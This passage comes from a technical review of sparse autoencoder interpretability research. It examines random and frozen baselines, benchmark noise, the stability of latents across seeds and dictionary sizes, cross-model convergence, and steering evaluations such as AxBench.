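| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The abstract states that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The frozen decoder achieved the probing score, and the soft-frozen decoder achieved the causal editing score. The interpretability score also appears to be the soft-frozen decoder's, though the main text gives it as 0.88.

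The fully frozen versions were clearly worse at reconstruction, including with JumpReLU, where they explained 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance, compared with 0.85. With BatchTopK they were also clearly worse at causal editing. They lost much less on probing. The frozen decoder's 0.57 overstates how well random directions do, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. Directions drawn uniformly explained only 0.43.

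### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The soft-frozen decoder came closest to the trained autoencoder overall, but its directions are not random. Suppose r is a latent's starting direction and f is a feature's direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction

0.8r + 0.6f

also has length 1. It has a cosine of 0.8 with r, so the rule allows it, and a cosine of 0.6 with f. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any feature, so nearly every latent can move this close to whichever feature reduces the error most.

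Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any latent's initial direction. This rules out a close match, but a cosine similarity of 0.6 does not require a chance alignment.

They also tried stricter limits. The table sets these results beside those for a completely frozen decoder with evenly drawn directions, and adds how close a latent can come to a feature at right angles to its start:

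| Minimum cosine with the start | Closest possible cosine with the feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A cosine limit of 0.95 lets a direction turn by only 18 degrees, yet this accounts for most of the improvement in explained variance and causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore a poor example of a dictionary that has recovered nothing. But the same results support part of the researchers' complaint. People who steer a model with a single latent assume that its direction is the feature's direction, yet the causal editing score hardly falls at a cosine of 0.31, which would be a bad match.

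Significance tests also suggest that "match" is too strong a word. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three seeds per version, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal.

In some layers, causal editing barely distinguishes frozen autoencoders from fully trained ones. One frozen JumpReLU version on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing score of exactly 0.5. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder. This is probably because an edit that changes nothing preserves all the other facts and so would score about 0.5.

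Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the same baselines alongside any new design and comparing the results on each score.

### Which half a score depends on

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) randomised the encoder and decoder weights of one of Google's published sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, then set its threshold so that about as many latents were active as before. In another version, he kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so that each latent was active at the right times but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

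He ran six tests from SAEBench, a widely used collection. Two were new here. Spurious correlation removal starts from a probe trained on biographies in which profession and gender always coincide. It sets the latents most associated with gender to 0 and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation sets to 0 the latents that matter most to the probe for one profession and measures how much more this harms that probe than the probes for other professions.

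| Test | Trained | Directions shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, broader set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The fully random dictionary scored lower on every test. Shuffling the directions left probing and interpretability scores unchanged, because both depend only on when latents are active. This explains much of what Korznikov and colleagues found. Both of their decoder baselines had an encoder that learned freely, so we should expect good interpretability scores whatever the directions were. Their frozen encoder is the relevant control for interpretability, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above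 0.7.

Random encoders do surprisingly well at probing. The fully random dictionary had about two thirds of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing (0.244 compared with 0.358). Its latents are random mixtures of activations that already contain information about the categories, and a probe that picks the best few of thousands of latents will find some that happen to correlate with the label. A dictionary that has learned nothing can therefore reach an accuracy of 0.75, which could be mistaken for modest success.

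### Noise, and scores that fall with training

Chanin also ran each test five times on one dictionary with different seeds, and calculated how far apart the scores of two single runs must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95 per cent level. The threshold was 0.008 for the broader set of probing tasks with five latents, 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for one-latent probing. The gap of 0.03 between the frozen decoder and the trained autoencoder on one-latent probing is below that threshold. Averaging over three seeds, as Korznikov and colleagues did, makes the comparison more sensitive, but they found no significant difference there either, so this test can't establish whether training the directions helped.

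For targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents silenced, two runs had to differ by 0.083, when the average score was only 0.094.

Two of the tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, have a worse problem. Chanin trained four autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at intervals. With 500 latents silenced, scores on both tests fell as training went on, although reconstruction improved, so going by these scores alone would mean stopping training early.

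He then trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, where he could compare each score with how well the learned directions matched the true ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a test ranked the autoencoders correctly. Probing for single features had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.76, depending on the number of latents used. Targeted probe perturbation with its usual ten latents had a correlation of about 0. For spurious correlation removal, the correlation was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, where better dictionaries tended to score worse.

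With ten latents, a perfect dictionary built from the true features also scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal. The same test had clearly separated trained weights, which scored 0.208, from random weights, which scored −0.002. Beating a random control is therefore only a minimum requirement, because a test can detect that a dictionary has learned something and still be useless for judging which of two dictionaries has learned more.

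Even probing stops being useful for comparing good dictionaries. With 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder identified single features with over 99 per cent accuracy, although their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin recommends dropping the two failing tests and considers the broader probing set, which has 113 tasks instead of five, the most reliable of the six tests.

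### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They used five models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, which come with their original weights from before training. They trained ordinary TopK autoencoders on activations from several versions of each model:

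- the trained model
- the model before any training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, left in place
- the trained model with a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never had the same input twice.

The last version was the control that should fail, since its activations have no stable relation to the text.

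The researchers scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. For each latent, a language model wrote an explanation from examples. It then received passages with certain tokens marked and predicted whether the latent was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the control with inconsistent inputs scored close to 0.5. Explained variance was also often similar. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who found that interpretability scores separated their trained one-layer model from a random one.

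The latents themselves were different. Those from the randomised models often responded to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers", "tasks" or "small". Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token i, within its strongest examples. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to ten has an entropy of log 10. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the randomised ones. The control also had latents with high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. But only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and had explanations that worked.

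One latent in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to house numbers in European street addresses. It scored 0.957, although the automatic explanation mentioned only numbers used as identifiers or counters. There is no reason to expect a random network to group "5" after "Seepromenade" with "8" after "Largo Augusto".

Averages hide this difference partly because latents that respond to single words are easy to explain. The latent that responded to "small" was explained as "Adjectives describing size". This wrongly suggests a semantic category, but a test that compares activating passages with random ones will seldom expose the error, because few random passages contain "large" or "tiny". A latent late in the trained model had five examples that all contained the company name Procter & Gamble, but its explanation described fragments of words, and it scored only 0.713. A dictionary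 can therefore score lower because its latents are harder to describe.

### What survives random layers

A network with random weights still receives real text, and the text has structure of its own. Suppose that an input vector x is a sum of a few sources out of many:

x = Dz

The columns of D are the sources' directions, and z holds their strengths, most of which are 0. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

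Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying x by W changes the directions of the sources, but the same few sources are active with the same strengths. An autoencoder may therefore be able to recover them from Wx about as well as from x. Even random embeddings give each token its own direction, so words can be the sources in an untrained network.

Real layers are not linear, so Heap and colleagues also tested a small random network with a nonlinear function. They built 256-dimensional vectors from 512 features, with about five active at a time, and compared them with Gaussian noise. Autoencoders needed much less activity to reconstruct these vectors than to reconstruct the noise. After both had passed through the random network, the difference was much smaller, and the noise had become fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely. Random layers may therefore make data look sparse as well as preserve sparse structure that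 is already there. The researchers do not claim to know which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

In chess, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues' dictionaries covered far less of the board when the model had random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the sparse structure of language data, unlike that of chess data, lines up with meaningful concepts. A further reason is that a network can identify the word "small" directly from the input, but to locate all the pieces it has to combine all the moves so far, which a random network doesn't do in a useful way.

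An interpretable latent is good evidence that the text contains some regularity, and that this regularity reaches the activations in a form the autoencoder can separate. Finding such regularities without labels is valuable for learning what categories the text contains. But the latent is evidence about what the model learned only if the category is absent from a comparable dictionary for the same model with random weights. That dictionary would probably also contain latents that respond to a single word. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is a much better candidate, since random layers would not be expected to give a picture of the bridge and its name in several languages a common direction.

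## Agreement between runs, sizes and models

If the data alone determined the categories, two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights would find the same ones. Elman and Zipser noticed that their copying networks found different categories in different runs, but they gave no counts. Researchers can now train the same sparse autoencoder many times and count how often each latent reappears. This test works on any model because it doesn't need a list of correct answers.

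### Pairing the latents

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in the next. To match latents across runs, researchers calculate the cosine similarity between every direction in the first dictionary and every direction in the second. They pair the latents one to one to maximise the average similarity, then count the pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7.

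The one-to-one rule matters when several latents in one run resemble the same latent in the other. If three latents in the first run all have a similarity of about 0.8 to a single latent in the second, matching each to its nearest neighbour gives three matches, while one-to-one pairing gives one. For dictionaries of equal size, the two methods usually give almost the same result.

Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are very unlikely to have a cosine similarity of 0.7, but this threshold still allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If f and g are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine similarity between f and f + g is 0.71. A latent that detects dogs would therefore count as a match for one that responds equally to dogs and an unrelated feature.

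### The same data with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same latent in the other dictionary, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For a feed-forward block of Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents shared 42 per cent of them. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent.

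They then compared nine runs on the smaller model. On average, about 35 per cent of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1 per cent would be unmatched in all eight. Some latents must therefore reappear in almost every run, and others in hardly any.

Many of the unmatched latents had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The latent paired with it in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10. So another run may not find the same latent even if its description is clear, and a single run misses latents that people could have interpreted.

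Larger dictionaries agreed less, and so did those with more active latents. Longer training increased agreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that more training data had a similar effect. They compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the reference, but only 2 per cent of the latents closely matched the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

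Ghosh and colleagues also prove that such dictionaries will agree, given enough data, if four conditions hold. The runs must minimise the same loss, the average loss on the sample must approach the loss on the whole distribution, training must reach the best solution, and that solution must be unique. Disagreement alone does not show which condition failed. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to training that ends in different local minima, which a better procedure might avoid, but a better procedure will not help if the best solution is not unique.

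### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 52 per cent of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

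To see which latents mattered, they set some to 0. Unstable latents are active less than half as often as stable ones, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Even then, removing unstable latents had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, while removing stable ones did much more damage. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent respectively.

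The unstable latents from one run lay largely in the same subspace as those from another, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data. They made 100 features in 32 dimensions, placed 20 of them in a single plane, and added up eight features at a time. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane, but different runs divided it up differently, and the features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the guarantee of a unique sparse description does not apply there.

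In GPT-2, however, the unstable directions spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane, while the stable ones spread over about 620. The researchers do not claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

The share of stable latents also depended on how the autoencoder enforced sparsity:

| Method | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
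|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed most closely between seeds, as Paulo and Belrose also found, but they may not be the most accurate. The L1 penalty can select the wrong axes, and it encourages absorption. Agreement between seeds shows only that a latent does not depend on the random start. Every run uses the same data and penalty, so all of them could make the same mistake, and the mistaken latents would count as perfectly stable.

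Dictionaries can also agree because they began training with the same weights. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one random seed for every dictionary in its first Gemma Scope collection. Identical starting weights may therefore partly explain the matches between dictionaries for neighbouring layers.

Stability passes one test that automatic interpretability scores failed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although some latents still had high-scoring descriptions. The drop is slightly surprising because random layers preserve much of the structure of text, so one might expect every run to learn the same single-word latents. But GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, three times the number of latents in these dictionaries, so each run may have learned a different selection. Gerasimov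 and colleagues recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter" in the abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which is reasonable if one uses it to reject latents and not to certify them.

### Designing for agreement

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) attributes the disagreement to three characteristics of ordinary designs and proposes a remedy for each.

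When activations cannot be negative, a dictionary often uses two latents with opposite directions to represent one quantity. The modified version allows negative activations and keeps the k with the largest absolute values.

Second, directions that are active together may overlap too much. An added penalty pushes such directions towards right angles. For two directions of length 1 with a cosine of c, the penalty is c².

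Third, the encoder works in a single step, which may be too simple to find the best sparse description. They replace it with one that revises its output five times, taking the previous activations into account.

Nelson and colleagues check both whether the directions match and whether the same latents are active, because encoders with identical dictionaries can still describe an input differently. For example, two dictionaries might both contain the horizontal, vertical and diagonal directions of a plane. One encoder could describe the point (2, 1) as 2 along the horizontal and 1 along the vertical, while the other could use 1 along the horizontal and √2 along the diagonal. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents.

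Their score pairs the latents of two runs, then divides the number active in both by the number active in either. They applied it to artificial vectors, to Pythia 160M and to DINOv2, a vision model:

| Version | Artificial vectors | Pythia 160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative activations | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
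| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The three changes together produced almost perfect agreement on artificial vectors but lowered it on both real models, even though the five-step encoder reconstructed the activations best. Nelson and colleagues conclude that training is now the main obstacle. They prove that the runs must nearly agree as the reconstruction error approaches 0, if the directions and data meet certain conditions. The error was 0.001 on the artificial vectors and 0.15 on Pythia, so the guarantee may be weak for Pythia. Another possible explanation for the lower agreement on real models is that their activations, unlike the artificial vectors, are not sparse sums of fixed directions.

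### From one latent to several

Even if every seed gave the same dictionary, the categories could depend on the dictionary's size. For instance, Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64 where a smaller dictionary had only one.

A simplified example shows why such a latent splits. Suppose every base64 token has an activation vector with a common part of length 1 and a part of length 0.5 specific to letters, digits or encoded text, with all these parts at right angles to each other. One latent along the common part leaves a squared error of 0.25. Three latents, each pointing along the common part plus one of the specific parts, remove this error, with still only one active at a time. Each new latent is similar to the old one, with a cosine of 0.89, but a one-to-one pairing can match only one of them to it.

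In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries do more than split the latents of smaller ones. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If a small dictionary already reconstructs a feature at its correct strength of 1, adding a second latent for it raises the reconstructed strength to 2 and increases the error. If the small dictionary lacks the feature, adding the latent reduces the error.

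Some latents in the larger dictionary captured information that the smaller one had missed altogether. Leask and colleagues called latents novel if their similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, because adding such latents to it tended to reduce its error. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smallest dictionary's squared error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the error of the dictionary that contained it.

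Other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents from the smaller dictionaries, which suggested that they were combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. In a dictionary with six latents, a blue square activates "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one latent, just as a sparse dictionary could have a single latent for [ba].

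They trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the first one's directions to separate such combinations into their parts. In the coloured-shapes example, the meta-SAE would be trained on nine vectors, each the sum of a colour and a shape. With only six latents, it cannot give every combination its own latent, but it can reproduce all nine vectors with one latent for each colour and one for each shape. The "blue" latent would then be active for the blue square, the blue circle and the blue triangle.

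The real meta-SAE had 2,304 latents for the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, with about four active for each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to choose the original latent from five. The model was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

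Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. They conclude that no dictionary size provides such a set, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones contain only combinations. A second autoencoder with far fewer latents than directions to reproduce must use the same latents for several directions, even if those directions are not really composite. This one also explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. For Einstein, the unexplained part may include whatever distinguishes him from other famous German scientists.

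### Several levels of detail

Different categories found at different sizes can all be real. A language model may represent music, jazz and John Coltrane, just as a map of countries and a map of districts can both be accurate.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn this reply into a theory that makes predictions. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of at most K "atomic" features from a fixed list. They prove that a dictionary smaller than the list can reproduce all the vectors exactly only if it sometimes uses at least 2K active latents. They also prove that larger dictionaries recover more of the features, starting with the most common, if the number of active latents is suitable.

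The blue-square example, where nine combined latents do better than six simple ones, is an exception to this because blue and square always have the same strength there. The theory assumes that the strengths vary freely, so blue squares fill a plane, and a single latent covers only a line in that plane.

To test the predictions, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two models that each turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components.

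They also found that detection of a broad category could fall and then recover as dictionaries grew. In a dictionary of 512 latents for one model, the latent for the initial letter "a" detected 96 per cent of the cases starting with "ab" and 99 per cent of those starting with "as". With 2,048 latents, it detected only 24 and 39 per cent, and "ab" and "as" had separate latents. In still larger dictionaries, detection improved again. The dip vanished when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, so they suspect that much of the splitting comes from allowing too few active latents.

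Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary never contains both a category and its subcategory does not rule this out, because it concerns an L1 penalty, which discourages "dog" and "labrador" from being active together. Peng and colleagues' autoencoders limit only the number of active latents, so both can be active whenever the limit allows.

The 70 per cent is also consistent with Paulo and Belrose's lower figures, because Peng and colleagues started from a small dictionary, whose latents mostly represent common features, and compared only directions. The persistent latents number about 2,900, or 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. The 70 per cent figure does not measure whether the other 98 per cent would reappear.

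### Do different models converge?

All these comparisons start from the activations of a single model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes more broadly that networks trained on different data and tasks, including images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests that fewer representations work as a network learns more tasks, and that larger networks are better at finding them.

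Their measure compares which items each model places close together:

agreement = average over items of (neighbours in common / k)

The score for each item is the fraction of its k nearest neighbours that the two models share. Suppose k is 2 and the items are the nine syllables used in 1988. If the first model places [ba] nearest to [da] and [ga], and the second places it nearest to [da] and [bi], the score for [ba] is 0.5.

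Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks agreed more with each other. They also compared language models' representations of captions with vision models' representations of the matching images. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. The researchers leave open whether this score reflects strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences.

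Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calculated how much agreement between models chance alone would produce in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. For measures that compare nearest neighbours, the chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 items. Other measures compare the overall pattern of similarities, and their chance level rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deep models because they have more pairs (576 for two models with 24 layers each).

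Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing between the two models' items many times and repeating the whole calculation. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall pattern disappeared. The agreement about near neighbours remained, but the distances to those neighbours did not match between models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that convergence is only local. It reports that models also converge on which items are related at a larger scale, if the distances are not required to match. The two teams agree that distances converge much less.

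### Similar geometry and identical categories

Two models can agree about neighbours without having the same categories. For example, if a model has a vowel unit and a consonant unit, rotating the plane of those two units by 45 degrees keeps every distance the same, so the neighbour score is 1, but each unit then mixes vowel and consonant.

Two networks can also have identical categories and a score of 0. If both have a vowel unit and a consonant unit, but the first network's activations vary much more with the vowel and the second's much more with the consonant, then the nearest neighbours of [ba] are [da] and [ga] in the first network and [bi] and [bu] in the second. With k = 2, the networks have no neighbours in common.

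Comparing single units is more direct. Huh and colleagues cite Dravid and others, who found "Rosetta neurons", units that respond to the same image patterns in a range of vision models. This is evidence that the models share categories, although models trained on similar photographs could share a category that reflects how people take photographs.

Similarity can even come from the design of the networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an overall similarity of 0.86 between language models with random weights and 0.61 between trained ones. Gröger and colleagues found that the measure it uses, centred kernel alignment, is inflated in wide models, so the exact values may be unreliable. But the models with random weights have learned nothing, so their similarity comes from similar architectures and the same input text, not from learning the structure of reality.

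*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a further difficulty, known in philosophy as the disjunction problem. If a unit responds to horses and also to cows seen at dusk, it may represent horses and respond to the cows in error, or it may represent "horse or cow at dusk" and make no error. A second model with the same responses would agree perfectly with the first, but this would not show which interpretation is right. The paper suggests that determining what a representation is about may require examining its role in a task.

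## Whether the model uses the categories found

A latent can reappear in every training run without corresponding to anything the model uses. In Menon and colleagues' arithmetic model, for example, one latent tracked the number of operands still needed, but holding it on or off did not change where the model ended an expression. To find out whether a model uses a category, researchers have to change its representation while the model runs. They predict how the output should change, then check whether it does and whether other behaviour stays the same.

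### What an edit can establish

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the usual edit, which Templeton and colleagues had used on Claude. The dictionary splits an activation vector x into a reconstruction and a remainder. Researchers set one latent's activation, z, to a chosen value α, recompute the reconstruction and add the old remainder back. Everything else cancels, which leaves

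x′ = x + (α − z)d

where d is the latent's direction. Setting α to 0 removes the latent's contribution, and a large α adds more of it. When researchers use such edits to push the output towards a concept, they call it steering.

Removing a direction and adding to it test different things. Suppose a model reads "the subject is plural" along three directions, A, B and C, and chooses a plural verb if the readings add up to more than 0.5. In real text, the readings along A and B are both 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, while the reading along C is always 0. If we remove A from a sentence with a plural subject, B still brings the total to 1, so the verb stays plural even though the model uses A. If we add 1 along C to a sentence with a singular subject, the verb becomes plural even though C doesn't affect the model's ordinary behaviour.

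Removing a direction may change nothing simply because the model has a second copy of the information. If adding a direction has the intended effect, this shows that later layers respond to it, but not that the model normally uses it. The direction need not be accurate either, since Korznikov and colleagues successfully edited facts using directions that had changed only slightly from their random starting values.

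### Steering towards 500 concepts

The best-known comparison with labelled methods tests adding a direction to the model's activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used two layers from each of the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of latents in Google's dictionaries. The training data for each concept were 72 responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model.

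In the detection task, a method had to distinguish passages that contained the concept from passages that didn't. Some passages without the concept were deliberately made difficult by using a related word in a different sense. The score is the probability that the method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering task, the model answered everyday instructions while the researchers pushed it towards the concept. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. For the methods that edit activations, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half the instructions and scored it on the other half.

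These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
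| Latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For detection, the "prompt" method asks a language model to rate the passage.

The sparse autoencoder did poorly at both detecting concepts and steering the model's output, and labels improved only detection. When Wu and colleagues used the training data to choose the latent that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell slightly. So the dictionaries often contained a latent that tracked the concept well, but it was not the one originally chosen from the published descriptions.

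The same gap was larger for linear probes, which were among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents. One reason is that a probe can use part of the activation vector to cancel interference. Suppose a layer's activations are (c + n, n), where c is the strength of a concept and n is something unrelated. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers c exactly, but adding (1, −1) to the activations raises c by 2 and also lowers n by 1. Moving in the direction (1, 0) changes only c. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept gives that direction if n has the same average in both cases, which may be why class averages steered better than probes in AxBench.

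The benchmark was a harsh test of what the autoencoder had learned in several ways. If a latent's published description was wrong, the benchmark tested it on a concept that it didn't represent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain part of the result. Labelled methods could also have picked up differences between GPT-4o-mini's writing and Gemma's, but GPT-4o-mini also wrote the difficult negative examples, which limits how much this could have helped. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, almost as high as the best-chosen latents.

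The comparison with prompting is of practical interest but provides little evidence about whether unlabelled learning recovers the model's categories. Developers trained these models to follow instructions, so asking for a concept in words uses an ability the models already have. Prompting doesn't identify the internal variable that carries the concept.

### Latents that respond and latents that act

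*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) suggests why a latent that detects a category well can be bad for steering the model. Some latents mainly reflect the text the model has just processed, and others mainly affect the text it produces next. Researchers usually name a latent from the text that activates it, which is the wrong evidence for predicting its effect on the output.

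Their method first compares a latent's direction with the model's output weights to list the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplify the latent. They then take the listed token that the model now ranks highest:

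output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no recognisable effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words meaning "hair". Amplifying it produced a fairly coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

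Few latents scored high on both measures. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Latents in the layers between scored low on both, possibly because they represent intermediate steps that don't match particular input or output words. These may be the most interesting categories, but they can't be found with either score.

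Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the 9-billion-parameter model, leaving out latents with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, repeated without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

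According to the abstract, filtering improves scores two- to threefold, but the scores had already risen before any filtering. That first rise accounts for 29 per cent of the total gain in layer 20 and 75 per cent in layer 31, and must come from some other difference in the procedure. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose latents failed the filter, whereas the other methods were scored on every concept.

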